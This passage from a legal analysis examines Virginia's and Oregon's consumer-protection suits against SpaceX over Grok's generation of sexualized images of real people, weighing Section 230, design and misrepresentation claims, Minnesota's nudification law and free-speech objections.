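| Hosting | X stores and displays the picture, and users may repost it | X has notice of this picture once the woman reports it | X, by removing it, and each user who might repost it |

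Harper's description is therefore wrong about uploading in this case, though it is accurate for someone who makes a picture in Grok's standalone app and then posts it on X. The images in South Carolina Roe's case never appeared on X, so her claim does not involve hosting.

The table also distinguishes knowing about a particular victim from knowing about the general practice. Perhaps nobody at xAI knew about the South Carolina woman before she complained, but people there could have known in early January that users were undressing women in images. Virginia's concealment claim requires only knowledge of the general practice.

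### Where the comparison with Photoshop holds

The comparison supports holding the user responsible. Someone who has Grok undress a colleague in a picture has wronged her just as surely as someone who edits the picture by hand. xAI has taken the same view and sued a user. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* points out that other plaintiffs were arguing that the company should answer for Grok's output. One of them is Jess Asato, a British Labour MP who has brought a claim in London. The user and the company can both be liable for the same picture, so the two positions don't necessarily conflict.

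It also rests on a principle that American courts have accepted, at least in copyright law. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony responsible for people who copied television programs on its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. But in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the court held that a company can be liable for infringement if it distributes a tool while promoting its use to infringe. Neither ruling governs a consumer protection case, but they may explain why the states emphasize Spicy mode and Musk's jokes. If SpaceX sold Grok partly on the fact that it would sexualize people, the company looks less like a seller of neutral equipment.

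The comparison with Photoshop is weakest on control. A traditional copy of Photoshop runs on the buyer's computer, and Adobe plays no part in its use. xAI received each request, generated the image and delivered it. When xAI limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, it changed overnight what millions of people could do. Adobe could not have done that with boxed software.

Photoshop is less passive than the tool in the analogy. For about twenty years it has blocked users from opening many images of banknotes. Its newer generative features run on Adobe's servers, and Adobe blocks requests that violate its guidelines. If one of those features produced an undressed image of a stranger at a user's request and an Adobe account posted it under her photograph, people would very likely blame Adobe as well as the user.

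A closer comparison is a photo lab that takes orders from strangers, retouches the pictures itself and pins them up in the street. If a customer ordered a nude of his neighbor, both he and the lab would be to blame. SpaceX could fairly answer that a lab employee sees every picture, while Grok handled hundreds of thousands of requests a day without anyone looking. That is a good reason not to treat the company as if it had chosen each image, but it should still be expected to build filters, because a company that automates a job also decides which checks to automate.

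Some AI companies do resemble the old Adobe. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters and run them without the developer's help, so the developer cannot reject a request. The lawyers for the minors in *Jane Doe 1* have since also sued one such developer, Stability AI. Lieff Cabraser, one of their firms, says that Stability AI trained its models on CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards, and that makers of "nudify" apps built on them. Harper's analogy would be a better defense for Stability AI than for SpaceX, although it would not address the allegation about training.

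### What each count blames SpaceX for

A plaintiff could argue that SpaceX is responsible for users' posts as if X had said them, that it built an unsafe product, or that it made false statements about safety. The Photoshop objection is a strong answer to a suit over users' posts, a debatable answer to a suit over design, and no answer to a suit over false statements. If Adobe advertised that Photoshop would never alter a picture of a real person to make her look nude, and Photoshop readily did so, customers could complain about the advertisement, no matter who had made the pictures.

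The counts, as Popular AI summarizes them, fall mostly under the second and third grounds.

| Count | What the state blames | Does the Photoshop objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia: SpaceX misrepresented which safeguards it had | Statements | No |
| Virginia: SpaceX misrepresented how well it enforced them | Statements | No |
| Virginia: SpaceX intentionally concealed risks | Silence about the product | Partly |
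| Oregon: SpaceX gave misleading safety assurances | Statements | No |
| Oregon: SpaceX did not disclose known defects | Silence about the design | Partly |
| Oregon: offering Grok without adequate safeguards was unconscionable | Design | Yes |

The two counts about the company's silence are harder to classify. The states would say that consumers were entitled to know about a serious hidden danger, and that a duty to tell them concerns the company's own speech. SpaceX could reply that the only danger was other people's misconduct, which everyone knows is possible with an image editor. The answer depends partly on how much users already knew. Few people in December would have guessed that a stranger could have an altered picture of them posted under their own photograph within seconds, but by mid-January it was international news.

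No count simply charges SpaceX with publishing users' posts. SpaceX can still argue that the states are making that charge under another name, since there would be no case without the images. Courts usually assess that argument by asking what the defendant would have had to do to avoid liability. SpaceX could have avoided the counts about its statements by describing its safeguards accurately, without deleting any posts. It would have had to change Grok to avoid Oregon's unconscionability count.

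### Section 230 and pictures made by a model

Section 230 is the federal law most likely to turn Harper's objection into a legal defense. Congress passed it in 1996, after a New York court had treated an online service as the publisher of its users' messages because it moderated some of them. Its main sentence forbids courts to treat a provider of an interactive computer service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". A company has the protection only if all of the following are true:

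- it provides an interactive computer service, such as a website or app;
- the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information;
- someone else provided that information.

The law overrides inconsistent state law, so it applies to attorneys general suing under consumer protection statutes as well as to private plaintiffs. It doesn't limit federal criminal law.

X easily meets the first condition. A generated image differs from an ordinary post on the third, because the statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. SpaceX therefore loses the protection for a picture if it is partly responsible for creating or developing it, even if the user is largely responsible.

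*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers Oregon and California, is the leading ruling on "in part". Roommates.com made people state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used the answers to decide which listings other users saw. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content and had no immunity for it. It did have immunity for a blank box in which users wrote whatever they liked. The test was whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. (Roommates.com won in the end, because the same court decided in 2012 that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.)

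One of the court's examples closely resembles Grok's situation. A website keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling of a user's message, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting, because that edit makes an innocent statement defamatory. The South Carolina woman's photograph was also innocent when she posted it, and she objects to Grok's edit.

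SpaceX has a reasonable reply, also from *Roommates.com*. The court said that a search engine does not develop unlawful content merely because someone uses it to look for a white roommate. Neutral tools keep their protection even if people use them for unlawful ends. On this view, Grok only makes the edits that users request, unlike the website that deleted "not" on its own initiative, so the unlawful element comes from the prompt.

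Unlike a search engine, which finds pages that other people wrote, Grok produces a new picture. The nude body makes a deepfake intimate imagery, and neither the user nor the woman supplied that body. Baltimore relies on this point in its complaint when it calls Grok "the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool", and it adds that Grok needed only limited prompts. The shorter and vaguer the request, the more of the result comes from the model, so a user who asks for a "sexy" version and receives a nude has a good claim not to be its sole creator. SpaceX's defense would be stronger if a user uploaded an explicit picture and Grok only changed the background.

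The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, took a similar approach in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022). The defendants ran websites that sold background checks. The plaintiffs alleged that the sites made reports misleading by removing the outcomes of criminal charges and substituting their own summaries. The court held that this could make the companies partly responsible for the content, even though the underlying records came from the courts. State judges in Richmond and Portland don't have to follow either federal appeals court on this question, but they are likely to read both decisions.

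None of these cases involved a generative model. *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) said in January that it remained open whether such a model creates its output or only hosts third-party content. The hints mostly favor the states. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect material an AI system generates, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, said much the same that year. But Gorsuch's remark was not a ruling, and courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote. In Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026), Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, said X would be immune if a third party had created the image, but because people were using the company's own AI tools, immunity "does not automatically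 apply to X".

The statute's wording gives the states the better argument about the images Grok generates, but their argument about what happens to those images afterwards is weaker. If one user downloads a Grok image and another posts it on X months later, a claim that X should have removed it looks much more like a claim over someone else's post.

### Claims about design and claims about promises

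Section 230 may not protect a company from a claim that doesn't treat it as a publisher. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned three young men who died in a crash after their car had reached 123 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displays a user's speed. Their parents argued that Snap had designed the filter negligently because it encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product without changing or removing anything its users said.

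Oregon wants its unconscionability count to resemble the claim in *Lemmon*. Testing a model before release and checking its output before delivery both happen before there is any post for the company to remove.

*Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024) shows how the comparison could fail. Carson Bride, a 16-year-old from Oregon, killed himself after receiving abusive messages through YOLO, an app for sending anonymous messages on Snapchat. His family and other users argued that the app's anonymity made it dangerous by design. The same appeals court rejected those claims, and a claim that the company had failed to warn users, because the harm came from what other users had written. But it revived the misrepresentation claims, because holding YOLO to its own promise did not make it responsible for the messages. YOLO had told users that it would ban people for inappropriate use and reveal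 harassers' identities, and the plaintiffs alleged that it never did.

Whether Oregon's design count resembles *Lemmon* or *Bride* depends largely on the *Roommates.com* question of whether SpaceX helped to create the images. If the images are users' speech, a complaint that Grok lacked filters is similar to the complaint that YOLO allowed anonymous bullying. If SpaceX did help, *Bride* is no obstacle, because the harm did not come only from other people's content. A case like Roe's is even easier for a plaintiff, because her complaint concerns an image that X never published.

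The statement counts appear safer because *Bride* supports them even if every picture counts as the user's content, but Section 230 could still bar them. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action under Section 230 that accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while it carried cryptocurrency scam apps, though the judge let the plaintiffs try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The Ninth Circuit had already ruled in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025) that Section 230 covered a dating app's general statement about providing a safe and secure environment, because the statement described the app's moderation policy and was not a specific promise.

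Some of the statements that Virginia and Oregon rely on are specific promises, and others are closer to general aspirations. X's January promise about revealing clothing is specific, like YOLO's promise to unmask bullies. "Zero tolerance" toward child sexual exploitation is closer to Grindr's wording, as SpaceX will probably argue. The states can answer that Google and Grindr were describing how they policed other people's conduct, while SpaceX was also describing how its own product would behave. Baltimore makes this point when it says the companies' rules against nonconsensual sexual content are deceptive because the companies "themselves, are violating them through Grok".

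The Richmond court's TikTok ruling also helps Virginia. Judge Richard B. Campbell held in October 2025 that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims, Insurance Journal reported. The state alleged, among other things, that TikTok designed its app to be addictive for teenagers. To get a different result, SpaceX would have to explain why a company that generates images deserves more protection than one that mainly shows videos made by others.

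### What courts have decided in the other Grok cases

The reported rulings in the private and city suits concern procedure, and none of them settles who created the images.

The proposed class action in San José that includes the South Carolina woman, Ohio Doe, New Jersey Doe and Roe is the furthest advanced. Its claims include defective design, so it tests the design theory more directly than Virginia's case does. xAI first tried to make the plaintiffs give their names. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that Judge P. Casey Pitts refused on 30 July 2026 and found their fears of threats and retaliation reasonable.

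xAI then asked Pitts to move the case to Texas. X's terms have told users since November 2024 to bring lawsuits in the northern part of that state. The company said that the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices of new terms and had kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen, and that New Jersey Doe had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind users to later changes. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that the choice of district was "a form of judge shopping", because companies usually pick courts where they have facilities and X had not. xAI also wanted a pause while related criminal proceedings went on, presumably those against Roe's father.

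Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that the judge refused both requests. The case therefore stays in California, where *Lemmon* and *Bride* bind the judge.

xAI has relied on its terms in other cases too, with mixed results. It sued Ashley St. Clair in Texas because she had brought her own case over Grok images in New York, and it asked the Texas court to keep that suit alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy case with no connection to deepfakes, another San José judge declined to enforce Grok's terms. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* reports that Judge Beth Labson Freeman found the notices on Grok's sign-up page and chat screen too inconspicuous to form a contract. On the other hand, xAI told Pitts that three judges in the same district had already enforced X's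 Texas clause.

These disputes matter less to Virginia and Oregon, since neither state entered an agreement by clicking "Got it". They could matter to SpaceX's wider defense if the company argues that users accepted responsibility for what they made, although the woman in the photograph made no such agreement about someone else's request.

In *Jane Doe 1*, the minors' case, three girls from Tennessee accuse xAI itself of producing, distributing and possessing CSAM, under a federal law that lets victims sue. They plead ten other claims, including one for profiting from sex trafficking. Section 230 may not block that claim, because Congress amended the law in 2018 to exempt some civil trafficking suits, but the girls would have to show that xAI's own conduct met the definition of trafficking, which will be difficult. They also say that xAI licensed its technology to outside companies whose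 apps made this kind of material. If so, xAI was one step further from the user, although the images still came from its model.

The plaintiff in another proposed class action alleges that xAI reused Grok's abusive images, including CSAM, to train the system further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Users played no part in that alleged conduct, so comparing Grok with Photoshop would not help xAI if the plaintiff proved the claim. Adobe could not defend itself by pointing to its customers' choices if it had collected their illegal pictures and used them to build its next product.

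Baltimore's case is the closest to the two states' suits. *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the defendants moved it from the city's circuit court to federal court in May. Ben Yelin, who directs a program at the University of Maryland's Center for Cyber Health and Hazard Strategies, told Technical.ly that cities often do better with state consumer law than with local statutes alone. Baltimore sued under its own ordinance, so his warning applies to the city and, if anything, favors Virginia and Oregon.

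SpaceX may find it harder to move the states' cases to federal court than a city's case. Federal courts can hear some disputes between citizens of different states, and for that purpose a city counts as a citizen but a state does not. Raising Section 230 as a defense would not help either, since a federal defense doesn't normally turn a state-law claim into a federal case. In September a federal judge sent Florida's consumer protection suit against OpenAI back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

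### How new a precedent would be

Harper is right that a ruling for the states could break new ground, but that depends on which count they win. Courts have long punished companies for lying about their products, and a judgment that SpaceX misrepresented its safeguards would do little to settle who is responsible for a generated image.

A judgment on design would be newer, though states have been making similar claims against social networks for several years. In the multistate case against Meta, a federal court let claims about addictive design and failure to warn go forward in 2025 and refused in June 2026 to decide the case for Meta without a trial, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Jones issues statement at start of trial against Meta*. Before the trial began, Meta tried to appeal, arguing that Section 230 gave it immunity. In August the Ninth Circuit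 dismissed the appeals because it had no jurisdiction to hear them at that stage (Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). If other courts follow that approach, companies that lose an early argument over Section 230 will often have to go through evidence-gathering, and perhaps a trial, before a higher court considers it, though Virginia and Oregon have their own rules on appeals.

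A ruling that a company partly creates the pictures its model makes on request would be new. Every company that runs an image generator would then have to assume that Section 230 does not cover the output. Those companies wouldn't automatically be liable, since a plaintiff would still have to prove deception, a defective design or some other wrong. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San José State University, told KQED that competitors would take notice if the San José plaintiffs forced xAI to change its practices.

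Other named experts have mostly addressed related disputes. Waldman spoke in January and Yelin in March, both well before the two states sued. Mike Masnick, who has long written in defense of online speech, argued in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that Minnesota's law against nudification tools was too broad. His criticism concerns a statute aimed at the technology, and it does not apply to a claim that SpaceX misled its customers. It is more relevant to Oregon's unconscionability count, because a judge who accepted that count would also have to decide which safeguards an image generator must have.

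## Free speech and the Minnesota case

Harper also warns that claims about harmful images can turn into censorship, citing a Minnesota law against "nudification", the making of fake nude images from photographs of real people. If a company faces a large penalty for every forbidden picture and earns next to nothing from a permitted one, it has good reason to refuse any doubtful request. If Grok refuses a cartoonist's lawful request for a picture of a senator, the public never sees the cartoon and probably never hears about the refusal.

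Minnesota is a useful example for her argument because its law covers more than nudity and xAI has persuaded a federal appeals court to suspend it. xAI relies on the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits the government's power to restrict speech.

### What the law covers

The legislature passed the law with one dissenting vote, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. In February, three women had told a House committee that a man they trusted had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of them learned in June 2024, before Grok Imagine existed, that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

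The text of the law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. The owner must not let users nudify pictures with it or nudify pictures for them, and nobody may advertise a service that does so. A picture or video counts as nudified if both of the following are true:

- it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show;
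- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person.

The intimate parts are the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. Minnesota borrowed this list from its sexual assault law, which uses it mainly to define unlawful touching. The inner thigh obviously belongs in that law, but in a law about pictures it can cover images of people wearing shorts.

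| What Grok makes from a photograph | Does the law apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic nude of a clothed colleague | Yes | It shows intimate parts that the original did not |
| The same colleague in a bikini | Very probably | It newly shows her inner thighs and part of her breasts |
| A man in jeans, now in running shorts | Perhaps | The inner thigh counts as an intimate part |
| A shopper who asks to see herself in a swimsuit | Very probably | Her consent makes no difference |
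| An obvious nude cartoon of a politician | No | Nobody would take the body for the politician's own |
| A swimmer in trunks, moved to another beach | No | The original already showed the same parts |

The law exempts services that require real technical or artistic skill from the user, which protects traditional photo editing. For other services, the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages. A company can violate the law even if it didn't know about the picture and nobody published it.

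### xAI's objections

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. As Carmenaty (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*, the company called it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Both adjectives have legal meanings. A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it can properly forbid. A law is content-based if it restricts speech because of what the speech conveys, and courts usually uphold such a law only if it is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim.

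xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without consent. It objects to how much else the law covers. By its reading, the wording would catch people in shorts, shirtless men and competitive swimmers. The law also has no exceptions for satire, journalism, medicine or politics, and xAI gives the example of a picture that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. It adds that the law bans pictures made with the subject's consent.

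xAI's objection to liability without fault may matter more. TechSpot reported xAI's calculation that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, at the maximum penalty of $500,000 per image. Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar who has written extensively about online speech, thinks the case may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable (Kosseff, 2026, *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*).

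The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a law that made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The court reasoned that under such a law booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, so customers would lose access to lawful books too. An AI company could likewise block lawful edits because it cannot be sure of catching every unlawful one. The comparison is imperfect because a bookseller doesn't write the books, while xAI's model makes the picture. xAI can also check the picture automatically before delivering it. But automatic checks make mistakes, and each mistake could be expensive under Minnesota's law.

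xAI also has a powerful ally. The US Justice Department filed in support of its challenge in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

### Minnesota's answer

Minnesota first argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. The state says Grok Imagine is a tool and the law controls what the tool can do, much as federal law restricts devices for breaking digital locks. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office also says that xAI cannot defend its users' right to nudify people while its own rules forbid it.

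Minnesota's argument about tools is hard to accept as it stands, because whether a service breaks the law depends on what its pictures show. Virginia and Oregon would also have trouble using it. Minnesota contends that Grok Imagine merely helps users make content, but the other two states may have to show that SpaceX helped create the pictures to defeat a Section 230 defense. For SpaceX, the more it presents Grok's pictures as its own speech, the harder it is for the company to argue that users alone created them.

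Minnesota has a better reply about swimmers. The state says its law doesn't cover a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo, only someone who was photographed fully dressed and made no such choice. Virginia and Oregon can make the same argument about consent, but it doesn't explain why Minnesota's law also covers edits that people request of themselves. The state responds that adults who want a nude picture can take one, but this is little help to the shopper in the table, who wants to see a swimsuit before she buys it.

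The state's reply about satire is weaker. The state argues that the realism requirement fully exempts parody because nobody mistakes a parody for fact. But the legal test is whether viewers would believe that the body part is the politician's, and they might believe that even if they knew the scene was a joke. The state also says in its brief that the shirtless strongman is acceptable if someone makes it without an automatic nudification tool, for example in Photoshop, which suggests that the law might well cover Grok's version.

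xAI says narrower laws would do, such as the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act and Minnesota's own deepfake statute. Minnesota objects that those laws act too late, because someone first has to find the picture, and prosecutors then have to identify the person responsible. More than half of victims do not know who that is, according to testimony the state cites. This is a strong argument for making companies block such images at the source, though it doesn't justify covering shorts.

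Minnesota also cites *State v. Casillas* (2020) to argue that nonconsensual sexual images have no constitutional protection. In that case, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing private sexual images because it passed the strictest First Amendment test, not because such images fall outside the First Amendment. The law passed largely because it was narrow. It covered people who intentionally shared an image and knew, or should have known, that the subject had not consented, and it had exceptions for medicine, education and matters of public interest. The nudification law has none of those limits, so *Casillas* is as useful to xAI as to the state.

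### The rulings so far

On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank rejected xAI's emergency request to block the law. On 4 September, he denied a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair later. xAI had sued almost three months after the governor signed the law, and Frank reasoned that it would have sued sooner if it had "genuinely feared" such harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest strongly favored the state, partly because xAI did not dispute the harm that nudified images cause.

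Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that xAI had warned of large penalties and the loss of money and users, but that the judge was not convinced these losses were likely soon. By then the company had already changed Grok's image tools in Minnesota. Frank might have written much the same opinion about a badly drafted law, so his ruling gives Harper's critics little help on the definition of harm.

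On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, ordered the state to stop enforcing the law while xAI appeals Frank's decision. The one-sentence order gave no reasons and did not reverse that decision.

Judges considering such a request normally weigh the company's chances of winning, the harm to each side and the public interest. The order therefore suggests that the judges took xAI's constitutional claim seriously. They probably also disagreed with Frank about irreparable harm, because the Eighth Circuit had ruled earlier in 2026 that courts cannot presume such harm just because a case involves the First Amendment. However, the Eighth Circuit also upheld a refusal that year to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes.

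Nobody outside the court can tell which argument persuaded the judges. It may have been the one about shirtless men, liability without fault, the lack of a consent exception or the size of the penalties. The judges have not held the law unconstitutional, and those who decide the appeal could still uphold it. Harper can fairly cite the order as a sign that the law is in trouble, but not as a finding that it is censorship. The appeal was still pending when Kosseff wrote about it in early November, and it appears to have been undecided in early December.

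### Why deception claims are different

Even a complete victory for xAI in Minnesota would not affect most of Virginia's case. Minnesota's ban on a type of image applies regardless of what the company has told its customers. Virginia alleges that SpaceX misled the public about its safeguards, and the Constitution gives misleading commercial speech very little protection.

The Supreme Court set out the leading rule in *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980). Commercial speech, such as advertising, qualifies for protection only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. The government can restrict speech that passes this test only if it has a substantial reason and restricts no more than necessary. A false statement that Grok blocks certain edits fails the test, so Virginia would not have to show that punishing it was the least restrictive option. The rule exists because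 buyers rely on such statements and the seller is usually best placed to check them.

SpaceX could still dispute whether all its statements were commercial. Nike raised the same issue after a Californian sued over its public replies to criticism of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's highest court held in 2002 that the replies could be commercial speech, and the US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the issue. X's January announcement and Musk's posts also came during a public outcry. The announcement is easier to treat as commercial because it told users what a product would do. A post in which Musk argues with his critics is closer to ordinary debate, so the states would be safer relying on the company's published policies.

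Punishing a company for not disclosing a risk effectively requires it to speak, which raises another free speech question. Courts usually allow states to require plain factual information about a product. But in 2024, X won a Ninth Circuit case against California over a law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. SpaceX may cite that ruling against both states' concealment claims. The states can answer that a warning that Grok undresses people in photographs is factual information about a product, whereas California had asked X to explain its views on contested kinds of speech.

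Oregon's unconscionability count has the most in common with the Minnesota law, because it does not require deception. But the First Amendment is unlikely to help SpaceX much if a judge thinks Grok should have blocked only sexual images of real children. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction over a picture that put a girl's face on an adult's body in a sex scene, even under the strictest constitutional test. If the judge thinks Grok should also have blocked every altered picture of an adult in a bikini, xAI's arguments against Minnesota's definition become relevant in Oregon too.

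### Orders that control what Grok produces

Harper's objection is stronger when the two states ask for an injunction than when they try to prove deception. A judge could order SpaceX to stop claiming safeguards it doesn't have, and Grok could still make any lawful picture. An order that Grok must never produce nonconsensual sexualized images would be much closer to Minnesota's law, except that a judge would write the definition instead of a legislature. SpaceX would then risk punishment for contempt of court whenever a filter failed, which would give it a strong incentive to block lawful images too.

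An order against deception could easily become a restriction on speech. In January, X said Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. If a court finds that this promise misled users, SpaceX can end the deception by keeping the promise or withdrawing it. An order to keep it permanently would remove that choice and turn a company policy into a government restriction on pictures. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the Supreme Court held that even an injunction that does not target a message must burden no more speech than necessary.

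Minnesota offers a little evidence of what a broad rule does in practice. Ticong reported that xAI had disabled nudification for users in the state and that its moderation of their image-editing prompts had risen by more than 10 percent. Some of the additional blocked requests may have been abusive ones that Grok's usual filters would have missed, and others may have been for harmless pictures of people in swimwear, but xAI's figure does not separate the two. The Minnesota change also suggests that SpaceX can alter Grok for one state at a time, so an order from a Virginia or Oregon judge need not limit what people in other states can make.

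A judge could avoid many of the problems in the Minnesota case by limiting an order to realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented, with exceptions for satire and news. SpaceX would have trouble calling that censorship, because its rules already forbid users to nudify real people. But the order would not cover most bikini pictures, which are a large part of what the states object to.

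## The states' cooperation and the court orders they want

Another objection is that the suits follow the same strategy, so they look more like a single campaign than the separate judgments of two states. There is plenty of evidence that the states cooperated, and they say so publicly.

Jones and Rayfield filed on the same day, and each named the other in the headline of his announcement. The Virginia Attorney General and Duncan both say the states worked "in collaboration" and call the other state's case "separate but similar". Oregon's announcement quotes Jones. The two complaints cite the same study, define the harmful images in much the same way and ask for similar orders. Both attorneys general are Democrats. Stanciuc reported that both have hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a Democrat who was attorney general of New Jersey from 2022 to 2026.

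### The outside law firm

Platkin opened his firm in February 2026 with three lawyers who had worked under him in New Jersey, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former NJ Top Cop Matthew Platkin Launches New Law Firm* (2026). The firm's terms with Virginia and Oregon do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether it is charging the states a fixed fee, an hourly fee, or a share of what they recover.

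A contingency fee, which pays lawyers a share of the recovery, lets a state bring a case it might not otherwise be able to afford. It also gives the lawyers a reason to prefer a large payment to an order that changes the product. Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* reported that some states said they needed the firms' resources and technical expertise, while companies' lawyers worried that firms seeking big payouts were steering enforcement toward a few large platforms.

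Rayfield has faced questions about outside lawyers before. Your Oregon News' *AG Rayfield let campaign donors lead Oregon's crypto case* reports that two firms that led Oregon's suit against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had donated thousands of dollars to his campaign, together with their employees, and that Coinbase went to court for records. The episode is a good reason for Oregon to publish the terms, though it is not evidence against Platkin's firm, which did not exist then.

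Republican attorneys general also hire private lawyers. Bloomberg Government listed five states that had used them against technology platforms in a single year, and four of the five (Nebraska, Kentucky, Arkansas and Utah) had Republican attorneys general. Texas, whose attorney general was also a Republican, worked with an outside firm in its $1.4 billion case against Meta, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Private Law Firms Are Quietly Powering State Privacy Enforcement*.

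### How unusual the cooperation is

Attorneys general often work together, and in much larger groups than this. The day after the Grok filings, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) announced that 42 attorneys general from both parties opposed Character.AI's plan to sell its users' private conversations. Lawyers for 29 states worked together on the case that led to a recent $17.1 billion settlement with Meta, according to Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal*.

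Republicans had also complained to xAI. In August 2025, before the surge of images, 44 attorneys general wrote to several AI companies, including xAI, about children's conversations with chatbots. Republicans from South Carolina and Tennessee led the letter alongside two Democrats, according to Sludge's *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (2026). Platkin, while still in office, led a follow-up letter in December with Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general.

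The January 2026 letter from 35 attorneys general was specifically about Grok's images. The attorneys general of Connecticut, North Carolina, Utah and Pennsylvania, two Democrats and two Republicans, led it. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that the signatories acknowledged similar problems on other AI platforms and the role of "bad actors", but thought Grok deserved special attention. They also asked xAI to act against the users responsible. Oklahoma's Republican attorney general repeated that demand in his office's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* (2026).

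The January letter weakens the idea that Platkin's firm invented the case. According to Kelley Drye, the letter described some of Grok's behavior as "a feature, not a bug" weeks before Platkin's firm opened. Jones's complaint and Rayfield's public statement later both called Grok's weak safeguards a "feature", which could otherwise suggest a shared drafter. The City of Baltimore also sued in March on a similar consumer protection theory.

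The two attorneys general who sued are Democrats, and Musk is a prominent opponent of their party, so politics could have affected who sued first. Republican signatories may also have thought xAI's January restrictions were enough, or they may still be investigating. In either case, a judge in Richmond or Portland has to decide whether SpaceX misled people, which doesn't depend on the plaintiff's party or choice of lawyer.

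Because the states cooperated, their complaints do not independently confirm each other. If the states shared research, they may also share its mistakes. For example, The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) says that the lawsuits attribute about three million sexualized images to an eight-day period, but the study they cite covered eleven days. The error may be the reporter's, or it may be in the complaints themselves.

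### What the states want from SpaceX

Both states want money and court orders, as Popular AI and others describe them.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | An order to stop the alleged violations | A permanent injunction |
| Restitution | Yes, for consumers | Not among the reported requests |
| Disgorgement | Gains tied to violations | Gains tied to violations |
| Civil penalties | Up to $2,500 per willful violation | Amount to be specified at trial; the law allows up to $25,000 per willful violation |

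Restitution gives consumers back what they lost, so someone who paid for X because of a false promise about safety might get a refund. It would probably do little for a woman with a free account whose photograph a stranger altered, because she paid SpaceX nothing. Disgorgement makes a company give up what it gained, and civil penalties normally go to the state.

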